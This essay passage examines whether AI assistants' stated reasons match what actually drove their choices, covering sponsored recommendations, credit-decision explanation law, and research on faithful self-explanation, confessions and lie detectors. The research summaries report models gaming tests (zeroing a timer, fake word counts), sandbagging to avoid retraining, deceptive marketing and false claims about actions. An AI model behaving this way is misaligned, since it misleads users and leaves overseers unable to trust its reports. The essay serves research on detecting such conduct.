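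Stated reasons can be incomplete even when no sponsor is involved. If ChatGPT calls a phone "my pick" because of its camera, the camera may be excellent, but that doesn't fully explain why ChatGPT chose this phone over the one it would have picked an hour earlier in response to the same question. The difference may be partly due to chance or different search results, and "my pick" suggests a more settled judgement than the system has.

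The sources cited with an answer can't show which web pages influenced the recommendation. In tests through OpenAI's interface for software developers, a search returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three of them. The developer version and the public version of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their source websites, which is a reason for caution about experiments, such as those on flights, that test a model outside the product consumers use.

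The audit didn't test whether sponsorship changed any recommendation. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without a commercial arrangement, and the companies control those arrangements.

### Training an assistant to sell

In the experiments on books and flights, researchers put the commercial motive into the prompt. Training on sales or approval could have a similar effect without any instruction to favour a product.

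In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In a simulated election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even though the researchers had explicitly instructed the models to remain truthful.

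These percentages are increases, so they don't show how common deception was. For example, disinformation that rose from 1% of posts to about 3% would have grown by nearly 190%. The audiences were also simulated, and real buyers might be harder or easier to fool. El and Zou measured what models claimed when trying to win an audience, not whether they misreported their reasons for a decision.

*Machine Bullshit* studies what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, statements made without regard to whether they are true. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever works. The term fits a model that has learned from ratings to say "it best fits your needs" because customers like it. The researchers developed an index of indifference to truth and a test with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Besides the increase after preference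 training, asking models to reason step by step led to more empty rhetoric and more misleading use of true statements, so longer reasoning may just give a model more material to select from.

Whether ratings would teach an assistant to hide its sponsor depends on how people react when they learn it has one. Tang and colleagues provide some evidence from a study of 179 people, who used a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled ones woven into its answers, or with labelled ones. People rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. When the chatbot disclosed that it carried advertising, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. Even with the disclosure, 49% didn't notice any advertisements.

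Training a model on these ratings would favour hidden advertising over both open advertising and none. This supports the assumption in the earlier payoff example that admitting to a sponsor earns a lower score than a reassuring answer. The evidence is indirect, because the disclosure was a notice on the screen, and people might be more forgiving of an assistant that mentions its sponsor when asked for its reasons.

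### How far the comparison with a salesperson holds

An assistant with a sponsor is most like a salesperson in what it tells the customer. Without saying anything false, both can praise the product that brings in money, connect it to what the customer asked for, and dwell on the faults of its rivals.

The assistant's bias has a different source from a salesperson's. A salesperson gains from the sale and would presumably try harder for a larger commission. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by almost 80 percentage points. At least in that model, the bias seems to come from following an instruction and to depend little on what the company would earn. Such an assistant is more like an employee reading from the shop's script.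 An employer can't remove a salesperson's wish to earn money, but the shop can remove the assistant's bias by deleting the instruction, unless training on sales has also built the bias into the model.

Customers also know that a salesperson is there to sell, so they can discount the advice. But someone who uses a chatbot for homework and medical questions may expect impartial advice when she asks it about laptops. When chatbots openly tried to persuade people in a study by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias.

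The evidence that assistants select favorable reasons is much stronger than the evidence that they give false ones. Current models readily make a one-sided case for a product when told to promote it, mostly using statements that nobody can show to be false. That case becomes a false account of the decision only when the assistant gives it as the reason for its choice and leaves out the sponsor's decisive influence. In the experiments on books and flights, nobody asked the assistants to explain their recommendations, so the results don't show how often an assistant would hide its sponsor from a student who asks directly.

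Selected reasons may also be harder to correct than invented ones. A developer can penalise an assistant for inventing an award, but a fact-checker will find no error in a true remark about a noisy fan. The bias becomes visible only when someone changes which product is sponsored, as Salvi and colleagues in effect did by assigning sponsorship at random.

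## Laws that require reasons, and whether a reason must name the cause

The shop probably has no legal duty to explain why its assistant recommended a laptop. A lender often must explain why it turned someone down, because being refused a loan can do serious harm. Europe and the United States word this duty differently, and legal scholars disagree about whether the stated reason has to be the one that produced the decision.

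### What the laws ask for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a contract makes such a decision necessary, or the person affected has agreed to it, they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether that meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

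The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

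The agency had this duty even though the phone company had made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It might also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the key passage, which refers to using a person's data to obtain "a specific result". The GDPR therefore seems to require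 an account that is readable and true of the particular decision. A general description of the system would not be enough, and neither would a sensible reason that the agency had not applied.

CK could not have checked such an account just by reading it. An expert consulted by an Austrian court said CK would need her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rule she had been given fitted other people's results. But those scores may involve trade secrets or other people's data. If so, the Court requires the company to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. That authority or court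 may therefore be the only outsider able to detect a false explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording is less demanding than the Court's reading of the GDPR, because "main elements" could mean either the factors that determined the outcome or the grounds on which the organisation defends it. The person asking has no obvious way to detect a false answer, although the organisation could test the system, as could a regulator with access to it.

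The 2026 amendments changed when the Act's duties on high-risk systems take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which covers uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk. In practice, people who have been refused credit probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

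American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule requires the lender to name factors it actually considered and to include every principal one. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

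The American rule requires lenders to give the cause, even if it doesn't make sense to the applicant. But lenders have some choice about which causes to name, because the commentary on the rule accepts more than one method of picking the principal reasons from a points system. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant is 12 points below the average for income and 8 below for length of residence among people who only just qualified, but 8 below for income and 12 below for residence among all applicants. The lender would list income first under one method and residence first under the other, and both lists would be true of the points system. Applicants can check their own records for errors, but they can't check whether the listed factors mattered without access to the lender's system.

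### Reasons fitted to a decision afterwards

These duties are hard to meet if nobody can follow how the system works. Developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the system on cases similar to the one being explained, and take the reasons from that model, as in the well-known method LIME. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call the resulting explanations "insincere", though they don't mean that software has intentions. The organisation presents factors that could have produced the decision as the factors that did.

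They illustrate the problem with an invented law school that admits people based only on their undergraduate grade average and admission test score. A neural network learns a curved boundary between accepted and rejected applicants. The explanation replaces this curve with a straight line that closely matches it in the middle. An applicant with a test score of 165 would get fairly good advice from the line. One with a score of 175 would conclude that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network would reject her below 3.4. She could spend a year raising her average to 3.1 and be rejected again.

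Fitting a new line for each applicant doesn't solve this. Babic and Cohen give an example of two rejected applicants who need different lines, because the line that explains either rejection would have admitted the other applicant. Each explanation looks fine alone, and the applicants would discover the contradiction only by comparing their explanations.

Babic and Cohen conclude that lawmakers should not require explanations of this kind. They would prefer organisations to start with a model simple enough to understand, such as a short points system, and use an opaque one only if there is evidence that it is more suitable. The simple model can be less accurate. In their example, it makes nine mistakes in 150 cases and the network makes six. They might accept lower accuracy in criminal justice or in allocating organs for transplant, but they don't want to ban opaque models everywhere. Sometimes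 a simple model may be just as accurate. They cite a three-rule model that matched COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, on data from one Florida county.

They object to approximations, so their objection doesn't apply to every explanation given after a decision. If a lender enters a higher income into its real system and the system approves the loan, the lender has learned something true about that system. A lender can use this kind of test to follow the Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result. The applicant still can't be sure of getting the loan next year, since the lender may have updated the system by then.

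### When the explainer has its own aims

A true statement about what would have changed a decision can still mislead, because there are usually many such statements and the lender chooses which to send. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if her monthly income had been above $3,000, her time in her job ten years longer and the loan $100,000 smaller. It would also have approved a man with exactly her record, but it deliberately leaves that out. Everything the bank tells her is correct, but it hides the use of her sex as a factor, which many countries forbid in credit decisions.

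A lender might select reasons in this way to avoid liability or discourage further questions. There can also be legitimate motives for withholding a reason, since a full explanation could expose another customer's data or teach fraudsters which transactions a card company flags. Martens and colleagues illustrate these risks with invented cases and call for research on how often they occur. Their paper shows that a rule against false statements would not be enough to prevent banks from hiding discrimination, though not that banks commonly do so. They point out that recipients currently have to judge the quality of explanations themselves, and they favour proposals to make developers disclose the risks to regulators in advance.

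Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) are more pessimistic in *Lost in Translation*. They find that the law requires reasons in order to improve decisions, respect the people affected, help them challenge the outcome, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that automated explanations do little for the first three aims but serve the last very well, because they make people trust the system. Having to give reasons can make a human official more careful, but a machine doesn't feel the social pressure that causes this.

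That point holds for the machine, but a duty to give reasons can still put pressure on the people who choose it. A bank manager who must send specific and accurate reasons has a motive to avoid a system that can't supply them. Whether this makes the manager more careful depends on conditions like those in the accountability experiments, such as whether the manager knows about the duty before choosing.

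### The defence of justifiability

Judges also give reasons, and an appeal court doesn't normally ask whether those reasons led to the judge's decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this comparison to defend automated decisions. They still reject explanations like LIME's, and argue that people affected by a decision need a justification instead.

The argument depends on the distinction between motivating reasons, which people act on, and normative reasons, which favour an action. In one example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

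A stated reason can be sound even if it did not cause the decision. For example, a judge deciding whether a law on "navigable waters" covers wetlands may privately want to protect them. Her motive does not affect whether her written legal arguments are sound, and an appeal court examines those arguments.

On this view, an organisation can defend a decision without knowing what caused it. If a hospital system places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital can discuss how urgently he needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how the queue treats different groups. Similarly, doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades because trials had shown that it worked, even though they didn't fully understand how.

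Babic and Cohen had rejected a version of this defence in 2023. They wrote that it would be unfair to demand that judges report motives they can't know, but that a simple algorithm can show exactly which factors led to its result, so there is no need to accept anything less. The later paper responds that simple models often aren't available for images, text or health records. The two positions still overlap, since Babic and colleagues continue to recommend simple models for critical decisions where they are practical.

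### A refused loan

Babic and Cohen discuss an example from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which a bank's opaque system refuses a loan. Hadfield argues that the bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low income or a short work history, whether or not that reason caused the refusal.

Suppose Maria earns $2,900 a month and has a credit score of 640. The bank refuses her a loan and writes, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." An investigator with access to the system then changes one item in her application at a time:

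| Change to the application | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Income of $3,500 instead of $2,900 | Refused |
| Credit score of 700 instead of 640 | Refused |
| A postcode in the next district | Approved |

Maria's income may be a good normative reason for refusing her a loan, since a careful lender could reasonably say no if the repayments would take 40% of it. But a higher income alone wouldn't have changed the decision, while a different postcode would have. The postcode is therefore the explanatory reason for the refusal, although Babic and Cohen would call it the system's motivating reason.

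The letter can harm Maria even if refusing her was defensible. She might take on extra work for a year, raise her income to $3,500, and be refused again. The bank may also be lending to people in the next district with the same income as hers, which would mean it doesn't apply the standard it quoted to her. If postcodes in her city track race, the letter also hides discrimination. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences, citing their lack of remorse, and never raises remorse with white defendants. The reason might be acceptable in each case, and the problem becomes visible only when many cases are compared.

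### When the defence holds

Suppose the bank had written a different letter: "An automated system refused your application, and we don't know which factors decided it. We think the refusal was right, because repayments would take 40% of your income. If you disagree, a loan officer will reconsider your application."

This letter gives the same reason without claiming that it caused the refusal. Maria can see that the bank is making an argument, and she can answer it by showing, for example, that the bank has her income wrong, that she has savings, or that it lends to other people in her position. Even the 2023 article is compatible with such a letter. In another of its examples, a court clerk looks for a pattern in a morning's parole decisions and tells a prisoner that he was refused because he lacked a high school equivalency diploma. Babic and Cohen say the clerk would do better to admit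 that he doesn't know why the judge refused parole, and to add that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

The right to object does little good if the bank can always find another reason. If Maria corrects the income figure, the loan officer could cite her credit score, and then her work history, so that no objection could ever succeed. American administrative law limits this tactic. As Babic and Cohen note, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) that courts may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

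A bank that doesn't know what its system relied on can't follow that rule exactly. But it could commit to the reason it gives, by reversing the refusal if the reason proves wrong and applying the same standard to the next applicant. The bank would then base its later decisions on that reason, even though the reason played no part in the first one.

A letter that honestly admits the lender doesn't know the reason for its decision might still break the law. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually considered, and the Court of Justice requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied, so a lender that doesn't know them can't comply. Under either rule, the lender may add a justification but must still give the true reason.

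One of the defence's own examples also raises a difficulty. Babic and colleagues describe a system for allocating organs that is fully transparent and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always make people trust it. But people would learn about the car rule only from a faithful account of the system. A patient given a well-argued justification based on medical need and the chance of success would never hear about the rule.

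The comparison with judges also has an exception. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so sound written reasons aren't always enough. A sponsorship deal, though not a bribe, similarly gives the student a reason to ask what decided the choice, however good the arguments for the laptop are.

The defence also doesn't cover reasons that a system writes for itself. Babic and colleagues think that people should generally write justifications, because this requires moral judgement, and they warn against using justifications merely to placate the people affected. Nicholson Price, reviewing the 2023 article for Jotwell in 2025, pointed out that anyone can now ask a chatbot why it said something, but that the answer may not be trustworthy.

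Suppose the bank has a chatbot answer Maria. The chatbot has her file but no record of how the scoring system reached its decision, so it replies, "We refused your application because your income was too low." This is worded as a report of what caused the refusal, but it is only an argument for refusing her. The bank could correct the wording with a standard notice, but Maria would still need someone with the authority to change the decision.

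## Ways to make truthful explanations pay

The bank's chatbot will keep presenting arguments for a decision as its causes for as long as people grade only how its letters read. Giving a false reason no longer helps the model if the grade depends on something it can't improve by sounding better, or if it isn't marked down for giving an awkward true reason. Researchers at companies and universities have tried both approaches, mostly since 2025.

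### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Training a model to give true reasons is difficult because nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance. A word that changes one model's decision may have no effect on another's. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by deriving the correct explanations from the model's own behaviour.

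In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it answers "to be helpful". The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and ask again. If the answer changes to "to take credit", the word made the difference, and a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward follows directly:

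| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

For each question, the model writes 16 explanations of its second answer. A program scores each one by checking for the inserted word, regardless of how convincing the explanation is, and training makes the higher-scoring explanations more likely. The researchers also balanced the data so that the inserted word mattered in half the cases. A model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would score only 0.5 on average.

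They measured the correlation between whether the word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For inserted words like "secretly", training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 in Qwen3 8B. If explanations mention the word half the time, they are right about whether it mattered in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

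Cheah and colleagues also inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and reported correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 after training. But they reported the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. Two methods are unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both models, so one pair may be a mistake, and the results for single words are safer to rely on.

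The yes-or-no training also taught the models to detect when a single word had changed their answer, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. Yet when researchers asked them to explain their answers, the models often failed to mention the influence and wrote, for example, that the word had not affected the decision. A model can therefore learn to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it, so a developer who wants disclosure has to reward it in the explanation itself.

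The trained habit carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on single words, reached a correlation of 0.178 on teachers' opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with single words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. A developer who trained the shopping assistant on adverbs and teachers' opinions therefore couldn't count on it to mention a sponsor. Training on sponsorship lines would be safer, and the developer could add and remove them to see which recommendations change.

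This reward has its own weakness, because the program checks only whether the word appears. "Jordan secretly stayed late because he is generous" would count as a mention, although the explanation gives the word no role. A model could also name the right word and invent a sensible reason why it mattered. Cheah and colleagues checked for cruder tricks and found no significant increase in copying from the question. The explanations became shorter, however, apparently because a model that writes less is less likely to mention a word by mistake.

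Before training, Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions mattered, but they didn't update these labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels, without the model describing its decisions any better. They acknowledge this, and they didn't measure how far the decisions moved or whether the models got worse at the tasks.

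### Carrying the habit to other tasks

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, looked at transfer in more detail. Their models classified short texts, such as "I hate waking up early", which a model would label negative. To find the word that mattered most, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its own label fell:

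influence of a word = P(label, full text) − P(label, text without the word)

They then trained the model to give the most influential word as its explanation. They also trained it to give two other kinds of explanation, in which it blanks out the word or replaces it with one that should reverse the label. An explanation passes their test if making the edit it indicates changes the model's label.

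Training raised the pass rate in 15 of the 18 comparisons, which covered two sizes of model, three tasks and three styles. For the larger model on the sentiment task, the rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Some of these rates are low because removing one word often doesn't change a label. Even the training examples for naming a word passed only 30% to 34% of the time on this task, so the trained models came fairly close to matching them.

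Training in one style also improved the others. A model trained to name the word that supported its label became better at editing the text to reverse that label, which suggests that the model had learned more than a fixed form of reply. Transfer between tasks was weaker, and only the skill of naming a word transferred consistently. After training on sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on a task about how two sentences relate and by 4.4 points on news topics.

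Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned tricks that suit the test. As evidence against this, they point out that the trained model cited words like "not" and "hate" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This evidence is weak, because a model with no insight into its own decisions would produce similar lists if it picked the most typical word for each topic.

Training may also have made the models less accurate. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their figures for news topics, the smaller model fell from 75.0% to 53.2% after training to name words, and the larger one from 81.5% to 59.7%. A developer would have to weigh more faithful explanations against worse decisions. Choosing the test is also difficult, because training improves whatever the test measures. Sun argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks and applications.

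### Reporting preferences that researchers planted

A model could pass these tests by spotting a conspicuous word in the prompt. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They asked models to report how much weight they give to each of several factors when the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Every option had five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total:

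score = weight₁ × feature₁ + … + weight₅ × feature₅

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character but never showed them the weights. They used a further 5,000 choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, and the models could not use common sense to guess the weights.

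In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested new characters, for whom the models had no planted preferences and had to rely on their own ideas of what each one would want. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
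|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reported by a model that never learned them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could report a good deal about weights that nobody had told them, and practice improved their reports. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80. The improvement in reporting the models' own preferences is more relevant to a real assistant, but it is easier to explain without self-knowledge. A model can guess from general knowledge what most people want in a breakfast cereal, and some of the gain may have come from learning to use the scale properly.

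Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined how they were choosing. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. For the student, an explanation's accuracy matters more than whether it came from introspection. The developer of the shopping assistant could have it choose between thousands of pairs of laptops, estimate how much sponsorship affects its choices, and train it to report that figure. But the figure would describe a general tendency, so the assistant might still be wrong about a particular recommendation.

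### Grading honesty separately from the answer

Another approach is to leave the answer's reward unchanged and add a separate reward for candour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with this approach on a version of the company's GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a user, the system asks it for a "confession". In this report, the model lists what the answer should have done, including any unstated requirements, assesses whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

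During training, a separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. The model therefore doesn't lose rating points for telling an awkward truth instead of giving a false reason. Boaz Barak of OpenAI likens the method to a tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and doesn't send them to jail, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*.

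According to the same report, the model confessed in 11 of 12 sets of tests that researchers designed to make it lie or cheat. One test required code that would solve a maths problem in nanoseconds, which is impossible. The model set the code's timer to zero so that no time seemed to pass, then explained this in its confession.

OpenAI puts the average rate of false negatives, in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, at 4.4%. That seems to be a share of all the test runs, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model broke an instruction in a quarter of the runs, it would have failed to confess to more than one violation in six. OpenAI attributes nearly all of these failures to confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake.

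The reward model that grades confessions doesn't have the right answers either, so a model might learn to fool it. To test this, the researchers used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

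Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a comparison of probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. If the rewards are otherwise equal, honesty pays when

a > d

Admissions are often easy to verify, because the model can point to the sentence with the wrong number of words. So even a judge that believes half of false denials will encourage honesty if it accepts more than half of honest admissions.

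The same inequality shows when the method should fail. Suppose an influence is so subtle that the judge would accept "nothing to report" 98% of the time, but would understand and accept a true account only 90% of the time. The false report then gets more reward on average. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a similar difficulty, in which training favours a reporter that predicts what the judge will believe. OpenAI's argument that the truth takes less effort than a coherent lie is also less persuasive when the lie is as short as "it best fits your needs".

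### What a model confesses to

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to admit this and name the objective it had failed. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In the version MIT Technology Review describes, the model had learned that scoring too well in arithmetic would get it wiped and retrained, so it gave wrong answers to stay below the limit.

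On this test, training seemed to make the confessions worse. The researchers read the confessions by hand and found that most of the failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to automated monitors, whose tasks included detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced a model. The monitors often did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped. The researchers weren't surprised, because a confession is supposed to report wrongdoing, and a hint can change an answer without the model breaking any rule.

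The shopping assistant has the same problem. It is following the shop's instructions when it favours the sponsor, so it could truthfully report that it complied with everything. A good confession might still list the conflict between the student's interests and the shop's as a difficult judgement call, but only if the reward model checked for such conflicts. Even then, the confession would go to whoever requested it. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept for monitoring and diagnosis, and the student would see the confession only if the company decided to show her.

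Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests a different way of getting models to reveal behaviour that researchers have planted in them, using 14 models and three wordings of the question. Confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording. A control model with no planted behaviour also confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, such as maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question. A judge who found incriminating answers more believable than innocent ones would reward false confessions like this.

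Training a model to confess may affect its ordinary answers too, because both come from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so honesty training can't change that answer. The adapter's report can still be false, so its training needs a judge or a set of known cases.

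### Logs and outside tests

Checks that don't depend on the model's account avoid some of these difficulties. The simplest uses a log, which the software around an agent writes as the agent works. A log would have exposed o3's claims about its laptop as false. A developer could automatically compare thousands of statements with logs and penalise the false ones.

This would reward true statements about actions, but an agent can perform actions for show. Suppose the shopping assistant learns that users like to hear "I compared six independent reviews". It could open six reviews after the sponsorship line had determined its choice, and the log would confirm its statement. To catch this, someone would have to change the reviews and see whether the recommendation changed.

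An outside auditor can do that, or delete the sponsorship line, without asking the assistant for any reasons. The cost depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two percentages gives the number of runs needed in each condition as

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share and d is the difference the auditor wants to detect. If the sponsorship line raises recommendations of a laptop from 30% to 80%, about 16 runs with the line and 16 without it will usually be enough. If it raises them from 50% to 55%, the auditor needs about 1,600 of each. A small bias can still be valuable to a shop with a million customers, and it is much more expensive to find.

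The auditor also needs access to the hidden instructions and some idea of which line to delete. The result applies only to the version of the assistant that the auditor tested, and a company can change the model or the instructions the next day. An audit rewards truthful explanations only if someone compares the result with the reasons the assistant gives customers and penalizes any difference.

Users today get only part of this. Many coding assistants show the commands they run and the files they change, so a programmer can check what happened. Someone using a shopping assistant can usually see its sources but not its instructions. She can run only a rough test, because a proper one requires the company's cooperation.

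### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal that a stated reason is false even when the text sounds right. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well this works in *Did you lie?* by comparing four lie detectors. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The third used the probabilities a model assigns to its replies, and the fourth was a language model that read the chain of thought.

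The researchers first needed models that were definitely lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat it as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had built to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the hidden beliefs. So they trained 13 models of their own, whose chains of thought showed what they believed. One believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but when she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it said it had no information about her gender.

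The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, these detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

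Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak signal could still be useful alongside other evidence. They also found a calibration problem in an earlier study, which had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Correcting the problem reduced the share of lies caught to 73%.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss confabulation. If the shopping assistant has no record of why it chose the laptop, the detector wouldn't flag "it best fits your needs" as a lie. Using a detector's score as a reward might also train the assistant to give false reasons that don't trigger the detector. Cooney and colleagues haven't tested their detectors in this kind of training and call doing so an important next step.

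Customers can't use any of this with a commercial assistant, because reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself. Developers have that access, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Cooney and colleagues have released their data and detectors for such work.

### Letting the model say it doesn't know

Many of these methods assume that the model has a true reason to give. It often may not, in which case the honest reply is "I don't know why I chose that."

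The largest developers' written rules for how their models should behave leave room for this. OpenAI's Model Spec treats deliberately withholding information that would change a user's understanding as misleading, though it lets businesses keep their instructions confidential. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to lie about itself or its reasoning, but lets it decline to share information. It also counts a technically true statement as deceptive if Claude uses it to create a false impression.

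By those standards, an assistant that knows the sponsor influenced its choice shouldn't answer "it best fits your needs". It could say, "I can't discuss the shop's instructions, but they may have affected my recommendation." That answer keeps the details confidential and still gives the student a reason to look elsewhere. The rules help less when an assistant doesn't know what influenced its choice, because it can give a false reason without trying to mislead anyone.

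A written rule affects a model only through training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in fields the training hadn't covered. This supports the hope that honesty can spread from cases people can check to cases they can't. But the result comes from OpenAI's own researchers, and a model's behaviour could improve in general while its explanations of its own choices remain as unreliable as before.

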